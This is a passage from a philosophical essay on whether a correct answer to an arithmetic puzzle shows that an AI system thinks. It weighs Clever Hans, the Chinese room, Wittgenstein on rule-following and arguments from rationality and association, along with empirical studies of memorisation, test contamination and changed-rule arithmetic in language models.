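Stumpf reported in December 1904 that Hans could not count, read or calculate, and that there was no good reason to accuse von Osten of fraud. He added that the failure of so much patient teaching to produce any trace of conceptual thought supported the old philosophical view that such animals are incapable of it, but one horse can't show that much. Pfungst was more careful and said that nobody had yet proved conceptual thinking in animals, or even suggested a suitable way to find it. Hans also had a real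 skill, since he read movements that a professional circus manager had missed.

### What a new question leaves open

Many of the problems Hans answered were new to him, so memorised answers could not explain his success. But the questioner did the arithmetic and Hans relayed the result, much as Jones relayed the grandmasters' moves. New questions therefore rule out memorised answers, though not every other way of getting the right answer.

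People who test language models can also give away information about the answer, as Hans's questioners did. When Hans made a mistake, they would ask by how many units he had gone wrong, and he could nearly always correct it. Someone who knows that x is 4, and asks a model "Are you sure?" only when it gives another number, is giving it a similar hint. Testers can avoid this by setting the questions and follow-ups in advance, or by having someone who doesn't know the solution ask them.

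It can also be possible to guess a puzzle's answer from its form. In diamond puzzles with a minus sign, x always lies between the two numbers in the equation, here 1 and 5. It lies closer to the 5 because the rule multiplies a by more than it multiplies b. Puzzle writers prefer whole-number answers, and the only whole number that fits is 4. A system that had picked up these regularities could get this puzzle right without solving an equation. If the minus were changed to a plus, though, the system might well still answer 4, when the correct answer is 7.

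Defenders of the performance view can fairly cite Clever Hans, because Pfungst exposed the trick from behaviour alone, by changing the conditions and recording what Hans did. Block's machine, by contrast, is designed so that its behaviour never reveals the trick within its hour. But Pfungst could choose the right conditions only because he had thought about how a horse might get the answers without calculating. Before he did so, months of successful performances had persuaded several respected naturalists that Hans could calculate.

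### Morgan's Canon

In the 1890s the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not explain an animal's act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. This rule, known in psychology as Morgan's Canon, favours explaining Hans's taps by his sensitivity to people's posture, and would have done so even before Pfungst found the exact movement.

Millière and Buckner suggest adapting a method from animal psychology to AI. Psychologists who study animals start from explanations such as reflex or simple conditioning and try to refute them. With a language model, researchers can start from the hypothesis that it is a lookup machine of Block's kind. This hypothesis is serious because experiments have shown that neural networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to discover. Millière and Buckner conclude that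 language models do more than look things up, since the models can flexibly blend patterns from their training data into something new.

This method favours denial, because a determined sceptic can nearly always think of some lower process that might have produced the behaviour. Gilestro gives the example of New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another. Sceptics attributed these feats to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to a specialised adaptation, and scientists took decades to accept that the crows reason about causes. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour in advance. Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of holding animals to an idealised picture of human thought. People also rely on habits and rules of thumb. A pupil, for example,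 may solve the diamond puzzle by trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn.

De Waal also argues that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that they have similar motives than to invent a hidden difference. This is a good argument about chimpanzees, but it gives little reason to attribute thinking to language models, which are not related to us by descent.

Deciding what counts as lower is also difficult. Looking up an answer seems to take less ability than working it out, but a table is far more complicated than a formula. If the four numbers in the diamond puzzles ran to 999 instead of 99, the table would have to be about ten thousand times as large, while the formula would stay the same. So preferring the lower faculty can mean choosing the more complicated explanation.

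Believers also have ways of protecting their verdict. Before one test in which he would not know the number, von Osten warned that Hans would notice this and might play a prank on him. Gilestro asks sceptics to specify in advance a test that would change their minds, and it is reasonable to ask the same of von Osten. The Canon helps decide which explanations to test first. If nobody has yet ruled out a lower explanation, the question is still open, and the Canon is no reason to answer no.

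### The right kind of process

Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He thought this richness might have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but wished he could say more. Others have since been more specific.

Process theorists want to see a system use one method across many cases. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents numbers and has a way of combining them should manage it. In a halfway case, a system retrieves the answer to the most similar question it has stored. Yetman imagines a translation system with no entry for the word "kitty" that matches it to "kitten", because the two words share pairs of letters, and correctly gives the French *chaton*. This method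 fails quickly in arithmetic, where using the entry for 12 × 12 to answer 13 × 12 gives 144 instead of 156.

Yetman argues that language models are not always lookup tables, citing an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The network then made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When they trained it again with a quarter of the possible games left out, and tested it on games including those left out, its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time. A lookup table of the training games could not have produced that result. Yetman concludes that such models represent features of their subject matter, but leaves open whether these representations amount to thoughts.

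In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter standard. They claim that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as whatever generated the data, and that accuracy is not enough. Suppose a network approximates x² with straight lines, one of which passes through the correct values at 2 and 3. At 2.5 this line gives 6.5 instead of 6.25, a small error. If the network extends the same line to 10, it gives 44 instead of 100.

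This is a good reason to test a solver on numbers much larger than those it trained on. But exactness is a poor standard for thinking, because it would exclude a pupil who thinks hard but forgets to carry a digit, and would count the equation-solving program as thinking. A process theorist who wants more than a reliable procedure can require the system to choose its own method, adapt it and connect it with other things it can do.

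A good process should also respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. If somebody replaces the diamond with a star, calls the unknown y or swaps the two sides of the equation, the answer should still be 4. If they swap the 1 and the 5, the answer should become 2. Yetman calls behaviour robust when it survives minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including conditions that the system never meets. The shortcut that relies on whole numbers between 1 and 5 is robust in some of these ways, but it fails when the minus becomes a plus.

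Outside tests can reveal much of this, but a big enough lookup table would pass them too. Yetman therefore also requires that an internal state carry information about some feature and that this information help cause the system's behaviour towards it. A map of Toronto meets this requirement when someone uses it to find their way, but not when they use it to mop up milk. To test for this, researchers can alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes to match, as they now do with circuits in language models. On the diamond puzzle, the program that uses the formula computes 16 and then divides it by 4, so if someone changes the 16 to 20, it will answer 5. The program with the table never computes a 16, so it has no such step to alter.

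## The view that no arithmetic result shows thought

The program that solves diamond puzzles by formula meets many of process theorists' requirements, yet hardly anyone believes that it thinks. People who hold the denial view explain this by saying that thinking requires something further, such as a grasp of what symbols mean or a way of responding to evidence, and that a system can do arithmetic correctly without it. Most of them accept that some machine might think one day, but they deny that the answer x = 4 could show that it does.

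### Symbols and their meanings

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by shape and choosing which to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and both sets of answers seem equally good to the people outside. But he understands only the English stories.

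Inside the room, Searle does everything a computer running the same program would do. If he can do this without understanding Chinese, he argues, then running the program isn't enough for understanding. In his view, the program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meanings for those symbols). Philosophers call the missing property intentionality, which means being about something. A belief about hamburgers has it, but Searle thinks a computer's symbols are about something only for the people who use them.

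Someone could pass the diamond puzzle into the room with the numbers written as Chinese numerals. Searle would follow the rules for the shapes and hand out 四, the numeral for 4, without knowing that he had solved an equation or even that the mark stood for a number. He also writes that his car and his adding machine "understand nothing". People say that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, and he thinks they speak this way because tools are extensions of human purposes.

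Arithmetic suits Searle's argument well, because people also do much of it by manipulating symbols according to their shape. In a long addition, a pupil who carries a 1 into the hundreds column seldom thinks about the hundred it stands for, so people can get sums right without attending to what they mean. But following such rules is also a large part of what people call thinking a sum through, which helps Searle's opponents.

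The usual answer to Searle is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its defenders say the example focuses on the wrong agent. The man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If somebody then says that a subsystem inside him understands Chinese, Searle replies that his English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too.

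Gilestro defends the systems reply by pointing out that no single neuron understands English, but a person does, so one component's lack of understanding doesn't show that the whole lacks it. Searle designed his memorising man to meet this objection, because the man is no longer a component of anything larger. But Searle still has to show that if the man doesn't understand, no system inside him does either. The man's ignorance doesn't establish this because, as with the hollow mask, a part of someone can do what the whole person does not. Searle is right, though, that his opponents need some reason besides good answers to believe there is a second understander.

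It is also hard to know how far to trust an intuition about the man once he has to run a language model, because nobody has experience of people who have done anything like this. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. A man who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about 2,200 years to produce the token "4".

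The Ethics Centre, in *Thought experiment: Chinese room argument*, describes models like ChatGPT as the room "made real", with the training text in the filing cabinet. This is inaccurate, because a model doesn't look anything up in its training text when it answers, and nobody wrote its rules. But Searle's argument still applies to the model, because it covers any program, whoever or whatever produced it.

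Searle says that machines can obviously think, since people are machines of a kind. He holds that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, and that an artefact with equivalent powers would also understand, even without neurons. He considers it an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff could have minds.

Searle also concedes that if a robot acted like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational and even irresistible to credit it with a mind, provided that we knew nothing more about it. Learning that a formal program accounted for everything it did would cancel the judgement. On this view, a stranger's correct answer to the diamond puzzle is some evidence of thought, but a language model's is none, because we know from the start that it runs a program. Yet Searle accepts that human brains run any number of programs, so finding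 a program can't be enough to cancel the judgement. The program has to be the whole explanation, with the brain's special powers absent. He never says how to test for those powers, so nobody can check whether a particular machine has them.

### Success without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion without a thought experiment. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he presents language models as a new kind of agent. Van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz who disagrees with him, quotes his claim that we have separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". In 2025 Public Seminar published a conversation with Floridi about why solving a puzzle is not the same as understanding it.

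Floridi can accept the answer "4". In his terms, the model has acted successfully, but success is no longer evidence of intelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, he would drop the question of whether AI really thinks and ask instead what kind of agents these systems are and what their presence requires of us. This is sensible advice for someone drafting a law, who may need to know what a system does and who is responsible for it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the system thinks.

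Gilestro reconstructs the argument from Floridi's statements. It holds that intelligence requires processing meaning, and that language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, not on their meaning. They therefore lack intelligence, however well they perform. Gilestro objects that no observation of a model could change this conclusion for someone who accepts both premises. If a model solves harder puzzles, Floridi can call this more sophisticated statistical processing. If it explains its solution, he can call the explanation simulated reasoning. Floridi also introduced the term "semantic pareidolia" for people's tendency to find meaning in a model's output, as they find faces in clouds.

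Gilestro's complaint is really about the second premise, since it is no fault in an argument that its conclusion follows from its premises. Everyone agrees that developers train these models by statistical methods. Floridi's premise is the much stronger claim that what the trained model does involves no meaning at all, which needs its own evidence. Gilestro also notes that Floridi's 2023 paper cited failures at simple mathematics. Models have since largely overcome those failures, but the verdict has not changed. Gilestro would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender supplied an independent test of whether a model engages with meaning.

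Floridi's case is stronger for arithmetic than for most things. To apply 3a − b to 2 and 1, a system only has to copy the numbers into the right places and carry out two operations, which a spreadsheet can do. Arithmetic is therefore a poor test of whether a system handles meanings. This supports the claim that the diamond puzzle cannot reveal intelligence in Floridi's sense, but not his stronger claim that models have none.

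### Calculating as something one can get wrong

Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher whose 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics Turing attended, gives a different reason for denying that arithmetic results show thought. His reason applies even to a machine that handles meanings. He argues that to calculate is to follow a rule, which differs from merely behaving in a way that fits it. The planets move in accordance with Newton's laws, but they don't follow them and never make mistakes. If a calculator with a faulty part shows 8 for 3 + 4, the laws of physics have operated as usual, and it is people who call the result wrong.

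Suppose a teacher explains the diamond only by example, and says that 2 ◇ 1 is 5. This fits 3a − b, but also 2a + b and a² + b. More examples would eliminate those alternatives but leave countless others. Even if the teacher states the rule, the pupil still has to apply it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly and continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. Another pupil might similarly read "3a" as three times a up to 1,000 and four times a above that.

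*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains Wittgenstein's argument from such cases. If following a rule only meant interpreting it, any behaviour would agree with the rule under some interpretation. So a formula in the head can't make one answer correct and another incorrect. The difference depends on a shared practice in which people train one another and accept some applications of the rule and reject others. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to machines, arguing that they can produce results that match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because a rule-follower belongs to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what it does.

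*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recalls an extreme example from Wittgenstein. A god creates a copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes, and one of the people in it makes exactly the marks that an English mathematician makes during a calculation. Wittgenstein asks, "Ought we to say that this two-minute-man is calculating?" He suggests that with a different past and future, we might describe the same marks quite differently, for instance as decoration. The process view doesn't distinguish the two cases, because whatever goes on in the mathematician's head also goes on in the copy's. On this account, "x = 4" is weak evidence of thought from anyone, and the pupil's answer counts for more only because of the years of schooling around it.

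This argument doesn't rely on a hidden ingredient in the mind. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes Wittgenstein's 1930 notebook entry that "thinking is the use of symbols", and another remark that thought must be "something quite pedestrian". A good reply to the argument is therefore that language models already take part in the practice. People mark their answers, ask for reasons and point out errors. A model can tell a user that x = 7 is wrong because it makes the left side 20 and the right side 8, and it can withdraw its answer when somebody shows it a mistake.

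*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) tests how much of this can arise through training. Its agents start without a language and receive rewards for success in a shared task. They come to use signals consistently without being given a rule for doing so. The paper concludes that whether they follow a rule or merely act in accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, since the structural facts are the same either way. A follower of Wittgenstein can object that reward changes an agent's behaviour much as turning a screw changes a clock's, whereas accepting a correction also involves treating the earlier answer as a mistake. But if a model spots its own errors, explains them and avoids them in later puzzles, the comparison with a clock becomes harder to defend. The relevant evidence would be a long record of giving and accepting corrections, which is close to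 Turing's oral examination.

### Whether next-token probabilities leave room for reasoning

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues against the claim that language models reason, based on how they compute. Dictionaries and research papers usually define reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. Højer argues that this definition doesn't fit a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

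Højer describes such a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current state and returns a probability for each possible next token. The state is the text in the model's context window, which has a fixed maximum length. The model produces every step in a chain of thought, such as "4x = 16" and "x = 4", by applying this same function repeatedly. In Højer's view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities learned from the training data, and nothing in the training guarantees that the output will be logical.

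Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model conforms to it. The first is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after a change that should make no difference, such as replacing the diamond with a star. Suppose a model gives the tokens 4, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for the diamond version, and 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 for the star version. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04)/2, or 0.10. A stable model would score 0. The second measure is how far the model's probability falls short of 1 for a step that follows by a logical rule. If x = 4 follows from 4x = 16 and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the shortfall is 0.1.

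These measures are useful, but Højer accepts them only as evidence against reasoning. If the answer changed, Højer would conclude that the apparent reasoning came from regularities in the data. On this account, a perfect score would show only that the function was stable, so even a model that solved every version of the diamond puzzle would have given no evidence of reasoning.

The main problem with the argument is that its description fits too many systems. The equation-solving program is also a Markov kernel, since it takes in text and returns a distribution over outputs, with a probability of 1 for "4" and 0 for everything else. It obeys the laws of algebra without exception, so being a Markov kernel can't prevent a system from being logical and systematic. Gilestro makes a similar objection to people who say that models only predict tokens. Brains only pass on electrical and chemical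 signals when described at a low enough level, but nobody concludes that people can't reason.

A network can learn things that its training doesn't require. Højer is right that the training objective doesn't require logic, but nobody required the toy network with one weight to triple its input either, and its weight still approached 3. A lack of guarantees can't rule out reasoning, because people's reasoning has no guarantees either. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant details should not change a rational person's decisions, but their experiments became famous for showing how often such details do change people's decisions.

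Højer makes a stronger case about vocabulary. Researchers increasingly call a model's output "reasoning" because of its format, and Højer cites work by Steehly and colleagues in which even invalid chains of thought improved results on some tasks. A neatly written solution to the diamond puzzle may therefore be weak evidence of how the model reached 4. Højer prefers the word "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data, and plans to train small transformers on artificial data with a controlled logical structure. According to the paper, nobody knows whether language models can enforce logic even in principle. Højer would presumably give more weight to proof that a model enforces logic than to any number of correct answers.

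### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue from two premises: if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, and if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational. Because it can't be both, they conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think.

Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail the conclusion or at least support it. The first premise therefore allows for the many mistakes that psychologists have found in human judgement. Stoljar and Zhang don't present the premise as true by definition. They ask us to imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this isn't a thinker than to credit it with such extreme irrationality.

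Their second premise depends on what evidence a language model would have. Gottlieb and colleagues explain that, for Stoljar and Zhang, a model's starting beliefs are always about statistical patterns among tokens. To solve the diamond puzzle, it would have to move from a belief about a mark, "the token 4 usually comes after text like this", to a belief about a number, "x is 4". Philosophers call this a confusion of use and mention, as when someone argues that the number four must have letters in it because the word "four" does. If the model concludes only that "4" is a likely token, its inference may be correct, but it has thought about tokens and not about x.

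This is the weaker of the two premises. Facts about words often support conclusions about the world. Someone who reads "Madrid" after "the capital of Spain is" in a hundred atlases has excellent evidence about Spain, and Stoljar and Zhang require only that the evidence support the conclusion. This reply works less well for a new diamond puzzle, whose solution isn't in any existing text. But the model's beliefs, if it has any, may not be only about tokens. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of these theories. If a state in the model represents the number 16 and helps to produce the answer, the model can get to x = 4 without any confusion about words.

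Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, also make a blanket verdict harder to defend. They argue that norms of coherence, such as the requirement that a thinker's beliefs not contradict one another, apply to some language models and not to others. Coherence is less than Stoljar and Zhang ask for, since someone can hold consistent beliefs while ignoring the evidence. But the argument still suggests that one has to examine particular models before saying whether they are rational.

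A correct answer can't persuade Stoljar and Zhang that a model thinks, because on their account the model's evidence for the answer was of the wrong kind. They should be persuaded by a reason to think that the model's states are about numbers and that some of those states support others. Their first premise makes rationality a mark of thinkers, so if a model regularly drew correct conclusions about x, that would at least remove their objection.

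### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues attack the other premise, arguing that an irrational being must be a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang use "irrational" to mean making incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and any being that makes inferences is thinking.

Suppose the pupil believes that she can move a term across the equals sign without changing its sign. From 3x − 1 = 15 − x she gets 3x − x = 15 − 1, then 2x = 14, and finally x = 7. Gottlieb and colleagues test their claim against three theories of inference. This pupil would qualify as inferring under all three, though the theories differ on nearly everything else.

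Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Our pupil meets this condition because she takes 3x − 1 = 15 − x to support 2x = 14, although she is wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues compare her to someone who sees a straight stick as bent. She has still made an inference, on this comparison, just as that person has still seen the stick.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require less reflection. In what they call a bare inferential transition, a thinker moves from one mental state to another because of a rule built into the mind. Both states must be built from parts, roughly as a sentence is, and the rule must apply because of that structure. Nothing else may intervene to cause the move. The thinker need not be conscious of the rule, and the rule need not be a good one. For example, a mind might have a rule that takes it from "if it rained,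 the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained", although a burst pipe could have wet the street. The pupil's rule for moving terms is bad in the same way.

Cameron Buckner wants a theory that also covers animals and infants, so he starts from judgements of similarity. He describes lions that have learned to hunt giraffes that are stuck in a sandy riverbed and can't kick. A lioness judges that the present scene resembles earlier ones in which the hunt was safe. Gottlieb and colleagues add a night when a storm leaves the sand slightly too thin to stop a giraffe from kicking. The lioness can't see the difference, so she attacks and gets kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference. The pupil may likewise judge that her equation resembles others in which moving a term worked.

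This shows that a single bad inference is still an inference. Stoljar and Zhang, however, imagined a being that never gets one right, and they could reply that nobody would have grounds for saying that it inferred anything. That is a fair point about evidence, but on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory such a being could exist, because it could have bad rules and follow them every time. So total irrationality doesn't exclude thought, though it would make the thought very hard to recognise.

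Something can also be neither rational nor irrational, as a rock is, because it never infers anything. Gottlieb and colleagues call such things arational. They suspect that language models might be arational in a different way, as thinkers that only associate and never infer.

### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues identify association by what can change it. If the thought of a bell leads someone to think of food, ringing the bell repeatedly without food can weaken the link, which psychologists call extinction. Another method, counterconditioning, attaches an opposite value to the bell, much as a shock collar makes a dog dislike leaving the yard. If only these two methods, and not reasons, can directly change a transition between thoughts, the transition is probably associative.

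Gottlieb and colleagues then describe ways to change what a trained model does. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, gradually removes the habit, much as extinction would. Human raters who give low scores to "that's a stupid question" countercondition the model against saying it. Developers can also raise the temperature setting, which makes the choice of tokens more random. They don't count this as acting on the transition itself, and compare it to wiring someone's brain so that equations bring on thoughts of food.

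That leaves conversation, which they admit is the difficult case. In their example, a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9, which fits the rule 2x + 1. They grant that this looks more like real learning than association. But they hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. On this view, nothing in a prompt can become a belief, and a thinker has to believe a consideration for it to be her own reason for doing something. In the diamond puzzle, then, the model never believes the rule a ◇ b = 3a − b, so the rule can't be its own reason for answering 4.

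This is hard to accept because Gottlieb and colleagues define thoughts to include brief judgements as well as lasting beliefs. The pupil who reads the rule for the diamond may forget it within minutes, but while she holds it in mind, it is surely her reason for writing 3x − 1. The temporary activity in a network as it processes a prompt could play the same role without any change to the weights. To keep their argument, Gottlieb and colleagues would have to show that only a lasting belief can be a reason, or that nothing in this activity amounts to a judgement.

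They also consider whether a message might change a model's thinking rationally by directing its attention. They answer with Susanna Siegel's view that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. Applying this test requires already knowing whether the model infers, so a changed answer would not help settle whether it does.

The disagreement matters much less on Buckner's theory. He treats inference as a refined kind of association, so showing that a model associates wouldn't show that it fails to infer. The disagreement matters a great deal on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, and in that case Gottlieb and colleagues would accept evidence from inside the network. The evidence would have to show that the model's states have a sentence-like structure and that this structure produces the steps between them. In 5 ◇ x, for example, the model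 would have to keep 5 in the role of a and x in the role of b, and base its next step on those roles. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers don't bind values to variables in this way, but they think further work on the networks could answer whether they do.

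## Whether the puzzle was new to the system

Gottlieb and colleagues ask how a model gets from one step to the next. Many people have a simpler doubt, that the model may have taken no steps at all because the puzzle was in its training data. They often call this "pattern matching", a phrase that covers repeating a stored answer, copying the answer to a similar question, and applying a method learned from other people's solutions. If a puzzle was new, that rules out some of these but not others, depending on what was new about it.

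Sometimes only the numbers are new, as when a pupil who can add sees 34,957 + 70,764 for the first time. The diamond puzzle also has a new rule, but the question states it. A harder version would leave out the rule and give examples instead: if 2 ◇ 1 = 5, 4 ◇ 1 = 11 and 1 ◇ 4 = −1, what is 3 ◇ 2? (The answer is 7.) The hardest kind of problem can't be solved by any method the solver knows. Which of these four grades of novelty a puzzle has depends on what the solver has learned before. A child who has never seen an unknown on both sides of an equation would need a new method for the diamond puzzle, while a model trained on many worked equations would only need to apply a new rule.

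### Too many sums to remember

There are 9 × 10¹⁹ numbers with 20 digits, and about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of them. Writing out the sum of one pair with its answer takes about 60 characters. Gilestro estimates that a model like Llama 3.1 70B learned from 4 to 15 terabytes of text. Even if all 15 terabytes were 20-digit sums, they would cover fewer than one pair in 10²⁸, so a model that reliably adds 20-digit numbers picked at random can't be recalling the answers.

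Models have become good at long sums, at least when they write out their working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits are right. By that standard, GPT-5 got 98.4 per cent of additions and 97.8 per cent of multiplications right with maximum reasoning. With minimal reasoning, it got 76.6 per cent of additions and 14.2 per cent of multiplications right. A remembered answer needs no working, so this large drop is another sign that the model was calculating.

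The size of the models supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than its training text by Gilestro's figures. It can't contain a copy of that text, so it must have kept something more compact. He adds that this result is limited, since the compression program gzip also exploits regularities in text without understanding anything.

Both arguments are weaker when the numbers are small. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the training text of a large model may well include nearly all of them. Even the table of answers to 96 million diamond puzzles would fill less than one per cent of Llama's 140 gigabytes. So a model could have memorised the answers to small sums and still calculate the answers to large ones.

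Very small networks sometimes memorise when they have room to. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four networks on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with about 1,460 weights, got the missing four right in all 40 attempts. The other three, which had between 5,260 and 10.6 million weights, learned every problem they were shown but got the missing ones wrong every time. Barron and White conclude that the smallest network had too little room to store the problems and had to find a rule.

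But the smallest network had not learned to add. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and fewer than 5 per cent of the subtractions. So a correct answer to an unseen sum may show only that the solver can fill a gap between sums it has seen. Much larger or longer numbers make a better test. The failures of the bigger networks are weak evidence about models that add 20-digit numbers, because sums on that scale can't be memorised.

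### Remembered tests

The counting argument shows that a model can't have memorised all the possible questions, but it may still have memorised the ones on a particular test. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers are in the training data. Popular tests are especially at risk, because people copy and discuss them online. Gilestro accepts that this risk justifies precautions, such as keeping questions secret or writing them after a model's training has ended. But he objects to people who dismiss every result as contaminated without checking for overlap or saying what evidence would satisfy them. Having met similar problems shouldn't disqualify a solver, since it would disqualify every human mathematician too.

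These precautions are easy to take with arithmetic, since a program can generate any number of new questions and mark the answers. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), for example, generates 50 additions and 50 multiplications for every length from one to ten digits. Word problems take more work. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) adapts questions from GSM8K, a well-known set of more than 8,000 grade-school problems published in 2021. It turns 100 of the test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, fills in each template in 50 ways, and tests 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. It also includes versions with extra conditions or with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for four of the models.

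| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did a little worse when the names and numbers changed, and changing the numbers mattered more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed that models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate solution steps from their training data.

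The drops for new names and numbers are weak evidence for such a large claim. A model that can solve 80 per cent of such problems will typically score about 4 points above or below that on any 100 of them by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the score on the 100 originals as exact. They acknowledge that their results are not significant under another test that allows for uncertainty in both scores.

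*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran the experiment. The original study had reported that Gemma-7b's score fell from 50 to 25.6 per cent, but in the rerun it fell only from 48 to 47.7. Across the fifteen models compared in both studies, the average drop was 7.7 points in the original and 5.4 in the rerun. All fifteen still did worse on the variants. Contamination could explain this, but all the models were given the same 100 original puzzles, which may have had slightly easier numbers than the variants.

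The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. School problems rarely include a number that isn't needed, so the models may have followed the usual form of such problems instead of working out what the sentence meant. A pupil drilled on the same kind of problem might make the same mistake, though Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test pupils. Several models still did poorly after being shown eight correctly solved versions of the same problem, but some of the weaker ones improved a lot.

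Later models do well on the basic variants. In *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each scored about 90 per cent on them and did about as well on the original set. But by then the templates and their variants had been public for a year, so new models may have been trained on them too.

### New rules that the question states

Changing a puzzle's rules is a stronger test than changing its numbers, because remembered answers are then usually wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks that models did well, including two-digit addition. In ordinary base 10, a column carries when it reaches ten. The method is the same in base 9, except that a column carries at nine. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is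 63 instead of the usual 62.

Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 additions in each of five bases. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. GPT-3.5 fell from 99 per cent to 9.8 per cent. To check that the models had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked them which number comes after a given one in the new base. GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these right in base 9, so it had largely understood the base, but it still got most of the additions wrong.

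GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone does. This pattern would come from practice on common cases, not from a general grasp of how bases work. Still, GPT-4's score of 38.6 per cent in base 9 is far higher than a system that only recited base-10 answers could manage, and it rose to 88.4 per cent with sixteen worked examples in the prompt. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting. They suspected, but did not test, that people would also make mistakes in base 9 if hurried but could get it right given time.

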